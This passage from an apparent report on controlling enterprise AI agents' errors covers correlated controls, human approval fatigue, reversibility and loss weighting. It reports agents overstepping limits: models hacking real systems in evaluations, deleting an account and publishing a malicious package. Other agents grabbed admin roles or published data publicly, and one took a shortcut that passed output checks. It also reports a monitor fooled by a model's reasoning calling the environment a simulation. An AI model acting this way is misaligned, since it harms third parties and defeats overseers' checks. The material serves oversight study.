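The first term, βq, accounts for 93% of the miss rate and doesn't depend on the number of layers, so a fourth layer of the same kind would lower the rate only from 1.07% to 1.01%. A company whose controls share a cause of failure gains more by separating them than by adding another, since halving β with three layers would lower the rate to 0.59%.

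Engineers have typical values of β for physical equipment. IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests 0.1 as a presumably conservative figure for a first screening of nuclear plants. One checklist that Rausand and Lundteigen reproduce gives values from 0.001 to 0.30, depending on factors such as how well designers have separated the components. There is much less data for software. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* partly because operating data on shared software failures were lacking. Nobody appears to have measured β for the controls on an enterprise agent, so the 1.07% is an illustration. The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer, when it might defeat only two of three.

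There is better evidence on one kind of layer, an AI model that checks other work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on 28–36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

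Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent judges. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2.

A majority vote of all nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Fitting the beta-factor formula to the 51 shared failures gives a β of about 0.16. The sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so the models' failures could overlap less on clear-cut errors such as a wrong account number.

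Using a different type of checker may not prevent controls from failing together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade work against a list of criteria, and found that both went wrong in the same places. Comparing the checkers' answers does not reliably expose such errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a shared error can be internally consistent, leaving no contradiction to find.

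### What an agent's controls have in common

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the common property that exposes several components to it. Their examples include the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. Controls on agents often have one of these couplings:

- One broad credential: if the same key can make payments and change the payment limit, an agent that misuses it can get past the limit too.
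- One model that does and checks the work: a misreading that produces the error may also lead the model to approve it.
- Backups stored with the data: one deletion removes both the records and the means of restoring them, as happened with the volume-level backups at PocketOS.
- One false belief about the environment: if the agent, its instructions and the monitoring software all treat a live database as a test copy, none of them will flag a deletion.

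The furniture maker's automated check, monitoring and insurance could fail together even if they were entirely separate and had different managers, because everyone who chose them had dishonest strangers in mind. β might be low for a payment to a stranger, but it is close to 1 for a mix-up between two genuine suppliers. A company therefore can't apply a single β to every error.

### People who approve too many commands

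A human reviewer seems to be the ideal separate layer, since people don't share the model's training. Anthropic tested how well such reviewers do in practice and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code, its programming agent, had normally asked users to approve commands one at a time. In auto mode, a second model checks the commands instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

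A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automated check stopped 89% of the same ones. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, from which the full overlap follows:

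| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the check and a tester both had to approve each command, 110 dangerous commands (10.4%) would still have gone through, only six fewer than the 116 (11.0%) with the check alone. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, which were the ones where human review could have added protection. Six commands are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that a command the model misclassifies as harmless may look harmless to a person too.

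The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they do object when they have something they can judge, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because it is dangerous. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

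Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

All of this comes from a vendor explaining a change to its own product. The testers worked on an artificial task with none of their own data at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on their own database. The real sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and only from those already flagged, so 6.3% and 2.4% are not rates of harm in ordinary use. Users who choose auto mode may also give the agent different work.

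The study is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands when they face a stream of prompts, but a company should not assume that an automated check will stop 89% of its own agent's errors. The check's miss rate depends on the actions in the test. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. AmPermBench, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate.

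### Fewer and clearer prompts

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money or deleting something. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided whether to approve each action separately blocked about 60% of these, and an automated review blocked about 54%.

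The actions were easier to understand than programming commands, and there were only 18 of them. More than a third were out of bounds, which probably kept the participants more alert than they would be in ordinary work.

A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. Only "never" would have blocked an action without their attention at the time, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent proposed the action. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

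Incidents also suggest that prompts can be too frequent and too unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the software had approved the action automatically, typically because the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends, based on how software practitioners make such decisions, that prompts also state whether the user could recover from the action.

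Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can therefore make the reviewer less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited supply and assumes that each request uses some of it. It contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets 500 and approves a dangerous action among hundreds of routine ones. Its results come from a model of fatigue, not from observing reviewers, but they fit the decline Anthropic measured.

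To illustrate how large the effect could be with invented numbers, suppose ten of the furniture maker's 4,000 monthly payments are wrong. A clerk who has to approve all 4,000 and catches 10% of the errors stops one wrong payment. If the software sends her only the 200 most doubtful payments, including six of the wrong ones, and she catches 60% of those six, she stops three or four. The improvement depends on which 200 the software selects. It would include the Harlow payment only if it flagged searches that returned more than one supplier.

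Experienced users seem to move towards a similar division of labour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic measurements in which experienced users automatically approved actions more often than beginners did, but also interrupted the agent more often.

### What a reviewer needs

In July 2026, the research institute Data & Society published a study of why human oversight of agents often fails. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that a company does not get oversight just by placing a person in the workflow. That person needs four things:

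- Knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation of what it is doing, including its intermediate steps and assumptions.
- Control over its tools, data and permissions.
- Intervention in time to stop or correct a failure.

Passi and Singh found that developers concentrate on intervention, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. If the furniture maker's clerk received the prompt "Pay £38,400 to Harlow Packing?", she could intervene, but she would have no reason to unless she knew that the agent confuses similar names and could see that its search had found two suppliers.

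The study draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and combining the averages. That fly moved at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the permitted margin and would have passed a check of the output. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong answer.

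Passi and Singh describe three points at which people can oversee an agent, each with its own difficulty. Before the work starts, people can set limits and give guidance, but spelling out every detail defeats the purpose of delegating. While the agent works, they can monitor it, but it may act faster than they can follow. Afterwards, they can audit the record, but it may be very long. In one case, five agents exchanged 90 messages with a total of 7,230 words to answer a single question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

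More reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people who rarely find mistakes stop looking for them. UCSF had dropped the human check on its packing robot for a similar reason.

The study therefore puts much of the responsibility on developers and on the companies that use agents. Developers should let a reviewer click on part of a result and trace how the agent produced it. Companies should give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop the agent, and should secure a right to the vendor's logs before anything goes wrong. Without these measures, a reviewer may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they could not have prevented.

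Fieldwork like this can explain how oversight fails, but it can't measure how much harm the four conditions would prevent. The conditions could plausibly explain Anthropic's figures, since users can get some idea of what the agent intends from a plan but may learn very little from a single command.

### Tests that were not sealed off

In 2026, a false assumption undermined several controls at once at Anthropic. The company was testing its models' hacking skills in exercises built by a partner, Irregular. In each exercise, the model was instructed to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information, and was told that it had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Models broke into real organisations' systems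 in four incidents, covering seven runs.

The belief that the exercises were sealed off made other precautions seem unnecessary. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is usual in such tests. The instructions did not list which systems were off limits. Nobody monitored the logs closely enough to notice the problem as it happened. Each of these choices was defensible if the models could reach only fictional targets, but the open connection made the combination dangerous.

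In one exercise, the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company's website, took it for part of the exercise, downloaded user data and deleted an account. This was the same kind of mistake as the Harlow mix-up, but with far worse consequences for the company. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where most Python programmers get their software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

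The same false belief could also have caused a later control to fail. In September, Anthropic tested whether a monitoring system that reviews records after the event would have caught the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation, which the monitor accepted as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

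Instructions were also unreliable. The researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents mainly as an operational failure that had misled the models. In its September report, it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the tool results one at a time without the history of the run, judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly acknowledged evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

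These were hacking tests in which the models were told to attack something, so they are weak evidence of how often an accounts agent would do harm. Anthropic's finding of misalignment also makes them borderline cases of error for this report. But companies make similar assumptions about their own test systems. A team may turn off approvals and give an agent full access because "it's only the test database", and one wrong address in a settings file can then expose the live database. Before starting, the team could try to reach the live database from the test system and confirm that the attempt fails.

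### Controls that act independently of the agent

PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour, without help from Anthropic, Irregular or Mythos 5. The removal did not depend on whether the model believed the package was part of a simulation. It came too late for the 15 systems that had installed the package, but it limited the damage.

Permissions, delayed deletion, separate backups and hardware interlocks also work regardless of what the agent concludes, as long as the agent cannot change them. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, no matter how badly the models reasoned.

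The automated check in Claude Code is partly independent. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. Anthropic designed it this way so that the agent could not talk it into a bad decision, and the experiment with the Mythos 5 record supports that choice. The company reports three actions that the check stopped in its own offices:

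- An agent could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.
- During a long session, an agent tried to stop programs across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.
- An agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control.

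Anthropic selected these examples, and nobody can know how much harm the errors would have caused. Still, similar errors have caused damage elsewhere, and these involved no attacker. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to a person. Because this happens rarely, that person may pay more attention than someone who answers prompts often.

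The check is itself a Claude model, so it may share blind spots with the agent it supervises. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In replays of the hacking incidents, the check would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% in a third incident, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

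Buying controls from different vendors doesn't guarantee that they'll fail independently. The IAEA warns that components of different designs can contain identical parts. Similarly, two payment checks from different vendors can both fail if they rely on the same supplier list and that list is wrong.

An independent control can be valuable even if it misses many errors. The three layers together miss 1.07% of wrong payments. Adding a fourth layer that misses only 10% of errors on its own, but has the same coupling, would lower this to 1.01%. Adding a check that misses half of all errors, but for entirely separate reasons, would lower it to 0.54%. At the furniture maker, such a check could compare the payee with the supplier named on the purchase order. It would be independent only if a person, not the same agent, had written the order.

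## How to weigh losses that cannot be undone

A company that has found several ways for an agent's error to get past its controls must decide which to deal with first. The usual method multiplies the likelihood of a harm by its severity. This works reasonably well for losses the company can absorb many times over, but it can give frequent wrong refunds the same score as a single loss that closes the business.

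### Likelihood times severity

Many companies rate each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiply the ratings and place the results on a grid called a risk matrix. Cox (2008) pointed out in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that national and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt these grids, although little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

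The ratings are coarse. If each band covers a tenfold range, risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. For instance, a cell for harms with a yearly likelihood of 1–10% and a cost of £10,000–£100,000 covers average losses from £100 to £10,000 a year.

A matrix can also rank two hazards in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) compares a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour with a leak of ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, and the ten-pound leak would be rated the greater risk because each spill is worse. But the one-ounce leak releases 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week.

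The likelihood of an agent's error depends heavily on the unit it is measured over. Someone filling in a risk matrix may give the lowest likelihood rating to an error that happens once in 100,000 runs, although it is far more likely to happen at least once in a year of runs. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore requires a stated unit for every rate, such as runs, payments or customers.

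Multiplying the average likelihood of an error by its average cost also gives the wrong expected loss when errors are more likely at the times when they cost more. Suppose 1% of an agent's payments go wrong in quiet weeks, at £1,000 each, and 5% go wrong in busy weeks, at £10,000 each. If half of all payments fall in busy weeks, the average likelihood (3%) times the average cost (£5,500) is £165 per payment, but the true average loss is £255. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports a simulation of financial agents in which the average loss was $1,775 per episode, while multiplying the averages gave $838. Attackers triggered nearly all of the worst episodes in that simulation, so its loss figures are weak evidence of how much accidental errors would cost.

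Multiplying likelihood by severity is still useful for choosing which of an agent's actions to check. *CASEL* (2026), which presents a method for deciding when an agent should act or stop, compared three ways of ranking proposed actions. Ranking by likelihood times severity left 49% less risk among the actions that went ahead than ranking by likelihood alone, and 10% less than ranking by severity alone. A company that does not know its agent's error rates could therefore get most of the benefit by ranking actions by severity alone.

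### Two agents with the same average loss

Suppose one agent issues refunds, another pays suppliers, and each completes 10,000 runs a year. The refund agent loses $200 in 1% of its runs. The payment agent loses $200,000 once in 100,000 runs. On average, both cost $20,000 a year:

10,000 × 1/100 × $200 = 10,000 × 1/100,000 × $200,000 = $20,000.

If the errors are independent, the refund agent's yearly loss will fall between about $16,000 and $24,000 in 95% of years, and the company can budget for it. The payment agent will lose nothing in most years, but it has a 9.5% chance of at least one $200,000 loss in one year (1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000) and a 63% chance over ten years. A firm with $150,000 in reserve cannot absorb that loss.

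The average loss is misleading here because no firm experiences it. Among 100 firms with the payment agent, about 90 lose nothing in a given year and about ten lose $200,000 each. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), a paper on a classic gambling puzzle, explains that an expected value is an average over many possible cases, but a decision-maker experiences only one of them.

*R-BED* distinguishes the expected loss, the stressed loss and a tail measure. The stressed loss is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, and a company can estimate it without assigning a probability. Calculating a tail measure, such as the average loss in the worst tenth of years, requires probabilities. For these invented agents, that average is about $23,500 for refunds and $200,000 for payments. A real company seldom knows its losses well enough to calculate a tail measure, and *R-BED* advises against inventing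 one. The company can still compare a stressed loss of $200,000 with its reserve.

Even the refund agent is safe only while its errors are independent. If a common-cause failure made every run go wrong, the reserve would run out after 750 runs, or about 27 days.

### Ruin and heavy tails

Ruin is a loss that ends an activity, so later gains cannot make up for it. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that the probability of ruin approaches 1 if people keep taking a small chance of it, and that they should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the cumulative probability reaches about 50% after 6,931 exposures. Few people take the same risk that often, but an agent that takes it on each of 10,000 runs a year would reach that probability in about eight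 months.

The argument assumes that the exposures continue and the chance never falls. If the company cut the payment agent's yearly chance of a $200,000 loss in half every year, the chance of ever suffering one would level off at about 18%. A company may reasonably accept a small risk of ruin for a short time while reducing it, so the phrase "as if it were inevitable" is too strong.

A less absolute approach is the safety-first rule of 1952, which *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) attributes to Roy. Under this rule, a company chooses the option with the smallest chance of falling below a disaster threshold. If the threshold is an empty reserve, the rule favors the refund agent by a wide margin. But a company following the rule literally would choose a 1.0% chance of disaster over a 1.1% chance, however much more the safer option cost.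 It could instead rule out options above some maximum chance of ruin, then compare the rest by average cost.

*Menger 1934 revisited* also discusses a rule based on the logarithm of wealth, under which a loss counts for more when it takes a larger share of what the firm has. Under this rule, a firm facing a 10% yearly chance of losing $200,000 should pay up to about $22,000 a year to remove the risk if it has $1 million, up to about $37,000 if it has $250,000, and up to about $55,000 if it has $210,000. The rule assumes that the gamble can repeat indefinitely, which is seldom realistic, so these figures indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

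The choice of rule affects which controls a company buys. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) treats a control as economically justified if it reduces losses by more than it costs. A $30,000 control that prevents an average loss of $20,000 a year fails this test. Under the logarithmic rule, the firm with $250,000 should still buy it, but the firm with $1 million should not.

All these calculations assume the company knows how large a loss can get. Losses have a heavy tail when very large ones are rare, but not rare enough to ignore. If losses ten times as large are 100 times as rare, each tenfold increase in size adds only a tenth as much to the average loss as the previous one. If they are only five times as rare, each increase adds twice as much, and the average depends mainly on losses larger than any the company has seen. The company's own records will therefore make the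 risk look low until one of those losses happens.

Insurance normally turns a rare large loss into a regular premium. If 100 firms with the payment agent pool their risk, they can expect about ten losses a year, or $2 million in total, and each pays a little over $20,000. But if they all use the same model and a faulty update causes the same error everywhere, the pool owes $20 million at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, warns that agents' losses could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. Insurers would then need much larger capital buffers, and with a heavy enough tail, each new policy would increase their risk faster than their premium income. The blueprint's evidence is a series of increasingly serious lawsuits, from one over Air Canada's chatbot to wrongful-death cases, which is too little to establish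 the shape of the loss distribution.

### The value of being able to wait

How dangerous a loss is depends on the size of the firm, but even a bank that would barely notice losing £38,400 has a reason to hesitate before making an irreversible payment, because it may soon learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument about environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. In Arrow and Fisher's example, a government can preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging, which cannot be undone. If people will learn more about the costs and benefits later, preservation has an extra value because it keeps the choice open. This is now known as option value or quasi-option value.

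Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the mathematics. Let A and B be the uncertain values of acting and not acting. Someone who must decide now can only pick the higher average. Someone who can wait for the answer can pick the better action in each case:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where E is the average over all possible outcomes. The result is never negative, and it does not depend on any dislike of risk. Fisher also showed that it equals the value of postponing an investment in the theory of Dixit and Pindyck, who compare an investment opportunity to an option on a share.

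Suppose the furniture maker's agent finds two suppliers called Harlow for a £38,400 invoice and picks one. There is a 0.5% chance that it has picked the wrong one and the money will be lost. Paying the right one promptly earns a 1% discount, worth £384. Paying immediately is therefore worth 0.995 × £384 − 0.005 × £38,400, or £190 on average, so an agent that has to decide at once should pay. Now suppose it can hold the payment for a day, ask the supplier to confirm the account and still earn the discount. If the check reveals a mistake, the company misses the discount but keeps its £38,400. The average value rises to 0.995 × £384, or £382. This £192 increase is the option value, and the company should accept the delay if it costs less than that.

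The OECD names three conditions for such a value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. A one-day hold is worth nothing if nobody checks anything that day. If the check catches only half the mix-ups, the hold is worth £96.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever people decide about the forest. Some information about agents, however, comes only from using them. A company has to use its agent to find out how often it misreads foreign invoices, but it can have the agent prepare those payments and leave a clerk to send them.

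### When waiting also does irreversible harm

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) turns option value into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) adds that the harm must also be serious, since losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but does not call for special precautions.

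Sunstein distinguishes this economic idea from the view that some losses differ in kind. People do not value a species, a friendship or a child in the way they value money, even if they would spend money to protect them. A hospital that enters a patient's death and a wrong invoice in the same risk matrix is comparing losses that differ in this way. It can avoid the comparison by deciding separately what an agent may never do alone, such as release a high-risk drug.

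The same essay gives the main objection to extra caution, which is that every delay also loses something for good because time runs in one direction. If a government holds up an oil project for five years, nobody can have the oil when it would otherwise have arrived. Precautions also cost money that the government cannot recover, and they may create new irreversible risks, as when a country replaces fossil fuels with nuclear power. Sunstein argues elsewhere that because there are risks on all sides, a rule of universal precaution would forbid every step, including doing nothing.

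The objection applies to agents too. A held payment can leave a small supplier unable to pay its staff, and a hospital agent that waits for approval can delay an urgent drug. That is a reason to choose carefully what to hold. Suppose each one-day hold costs the furniture maker £2 in staff time and annoyed suppliers. Holding all 48,000 payments a year would cost £96,000. Holding only 20 large payments where the agent found two similar suppliers would cost £40 and save £192 each, or £3,840 in total.

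Refusing to use an agent does not remove the risk, because people also pay the wrong supplier. *R-BED* therefore measures an incremental loss, the loss with the AI system minus the loss without it. If clerks lose £15,000 a year through wrong payments and an agent would lose £11,000, the incremental loss is −£4,000. The agent could still be the worse choice if the clerks' losses are all small and the agent's include one that would bankrupt the company.

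### How often agents take irreversible actions

The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public API and had Claude judge each one from its context. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer.

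Even when few calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include one. At a rate of 0.8% per call, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance (1 − 0.992^100) of including at least one irreversible call, if calls were independent.

Calls are not independent, because each run has its own purpose. A coding agent may edit files 100 times without doing anything permanent, while a customer-service agent may send an email in every run. At an average of 0.8 irreversible calls per 100, the share of 100-call runs that contain at least one depends on how those calls are distributed. It is 80% if no run has more than one, but only 0.8% if they are concentrated in runs that consist of nothing else. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) notes that errors also cluster, because one can cause the next.

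The sampling makes this harder to judge. Anthropic could not link its customers' calls into sessions, so it studied them one at a time. Agents that make many calls are overrepresented, and nearly half of all calls came from software engineering. The furniture maker's agent makes about six calls to pay an invoice, and one of them moves money, so only about 17% of its calls move money even though every invoice it pays includes one that does.

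The labels are uncertain too. Claude judged which calls appeared irreversible, and Anthropic could not inspect customers' data by hand for privacy reasons, although it checked the labels against internal data where possible. Small mistakes matter because the category is so rare. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of reversible calls as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 calls labelled irreversible would be mistakes. If it missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6%. For many actions, whether they can be reversed also has no fixed answer, which is why Waghmare and Sufi defined five classes of reversibility. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests in which nothing real happened.

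Anthropic says the figure for human involvement is an upper limit because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when none was. Involvement was also lower for highly complex tasks (67% of calls) than for the simplest (87%). But customers may review an agent's work in ways that Anthropic cannot observe.

The three headline percentages do not show how many irreversible calls had no safeguard. About 200,000 calls lacked a visible one, and these could include all, some or none of the 8,000 irreversible calls. The 0.8% figure also does not measure harm, since most of the emails and payments were presumably correct. The study supports the modest conclusion that irreversible actions were a small part of what one provider's customers did with agents in late 2025 and early 2026.

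### Reversibility in two frameworks

The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a September 2025 report with authors from industry, universities and civil society, uses three factors to judge how closely a company should monitor an agent:

- Stakes are how serious a failure could be. They are high if the agent handles sensitive data or affects somebody's health.
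- Reversibility is how easily someone can correct a failure after the agent has acted. The group lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible.
- Affordances are what the agent's design allows, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

When the stakes are high, an agent's actions are hard to undo, or it can take many kinds of action, there is a stronger case for automated monitoring that can stop the agent or alert a person while it works.

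Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, from June 2026, lists five factors that affect the impact of a failure: reversibility, the domain, access to sensitive data, access to outside systems and the scope of the agent's actions. Other factors, including the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task, affect how likely a failure is. IMDA notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers later obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

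The Partnership on AI's factors suit a company that has already chosen to use an agent. IMDA starts earlier, by asking whether the task suits an agent at all, and ends with whether the company can tolerate the residual risk. But if reversibility is only one part of impact in IMDA's list, a company that adds up the factors could let a narrow scope and harmless data offset an action's irreversibility. IMDA partly corrects for this by separately recommending human approval for irreversible actions, including payments.

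Both methods depend on correctly judging what is reversible. Dayos, one of IMDA's examples, scored its IT tickets on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. These tickets include access requests, which Dayos treats as fully reversible. But if the agent gives the wrong person access, withdrawing it later cannot undo any disclosure that has already happened.

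### Scoring the invoice agent's sequences

Judging each tool call separately can miss the largest loss. Suppose the furniture maker's main timber supplier, a foreign sawmill, emails its new bank details, and the agent enters an account number that belongs to another company mentioned in the same email. A clerk could correct the record in seconds, so the call looks reversible. The agent then pays the sawmill's weekly invoices of £45,000 into that account, each below the £50,000 approval limit. It marks each invoice as paid and answers the sawmill's reminders by saying so. After 12 weeks, £540,000 has gone to the wrong company, which may be unable to return it.

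By IMDA's factors, the impact of this sequence is high because the agent can change records, use an outside system and make payments that may be unrecoverable. The task is simple, which lowers the likelihood, but the agent has full autonomy below the limit, which raises it. The table uses invented figures to compare this sequence with two others.

| Sequence | Times a year | Chance of permanent loss each time | Loss | Average yearly loss |
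|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier matches a small invoice, and the agent pays | 47,000 | 1 in 1,000 | £100 | £4,700 |
| Two similar suppliers match a large invoice, and the agent pays one of them | 20 | 1 in 200 | £38,400 | £3,840 |
| The agent changes the sawmill's bank details and pays 12 invoices | 1 | 1 in 200 | £540,000 | £2,700 |

The change of bank details ranks last by average loss, but it is the only sequence that could use up the furniture maker's £500,000 reserve. The company does not need an accurate probability to see this. The average loss would be £27,000 if the chance were 1 in 20 and £270 if it were 1 in 2,000, but in either case the possible loss would be £540,000, which is more than the reserve.

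Adding up risk scores for each agent's tools can rank an agent that only reads data as riskier than one that can send money. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives tools that read internal data a weight of 0.5 and tools that make irreversible changes a weight of 5. With simple addition, an agent with 24 read-only tools would score 12, and an agent with two tools for sending money would score 10. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* instead combines the average risk of all steps, weighted at 60%, with the average of the riskiest fifth, weighted at 40%. If nine steps score 0.02 and one scores 0.90, the plain average is 0.11 and the combined score is 0.25. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) similarly gives extra weight to the worst outcomes of whole workflows.

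Keeping a running total of risk does not always reduce harm. When *CASEL* gave each task a fixed risk budget, one of its measures of harm was 11.8%, compared with 7.0% without the budget, because the system used its checks on low-risk actions late in long tasks. A running total of money paid to one account is different because the money lost adds up.

The three sequences need different treatment. Checking 47,000 small payments would cost £47,000, at £1 per check, and save at most £4,700, so the furniture maker can leave them to the agent and audit a sample. It can hold the 20 ambiguous payments for a day while a clerk confirms the payee. After a change of bank details, the payment system could block further payments until the supplier confirms that the first one arrived, which would cut the largest loss from £540,000 to £45,000. If the agent first sent a £1 test payment and a clerk phoned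 the sawmill on its old number to check that it had arrived, the company would risk only £1 and still pay the sawmill on time.

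## How to assess harms that no policy names

The furniture maker could rank its three payment sequences because somebody had already described them. Nobody had identified the mix-up between Harlow Packaging and Harlow Packing as a risk until the money was gone. A company can't estimate the likelihood or severity of a harm it hasn't identified, so it needs ways to find such harms in advance and limits that still help with the ones it misses.

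### Three gaps in the rules

A company's policies can miss a harm for three reasons, and the invoice agent could run into any of them:

- A known hazard that no rule covers: every clerk knows to hold back payment when timber arrives rotten, because suppliers settle complaints faster while they are waiting for their money. Nobody wrote this into the agent's instructions. The delivery record says that the timber arrived, so the agent pays.
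- A harmful combination of permitted steps: the agent may pay invoices early to earn a discount. One Monday it starts paying £480,000 of invoices that aren't due for weeks, each of them correct and below £50,000. On Friday the account can't cover the wages.
- A hazard nobody has thought of: a supplier's invoice states in small print that payment accepts a new contract with a five-year minimum order. The agent checks the amount and pays, and a court might hold the company to the contract.

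Different people notice different hazards. A commercial lawyer might spot the small print at once, and the company could then write a rule about it.

### Failure mode analysis

The American military introduced failure mode and effects analysis in the late 1940s. An analyst lists every part of a system and writes down how each could fail, what would follow and who would notice. A few lines for the invoice agent might look like this:

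| Part | Possible failure | Effect | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier search | Returns two similar suppliers | The agent may pay the wrong one | The unpaid supplier, weeks later |
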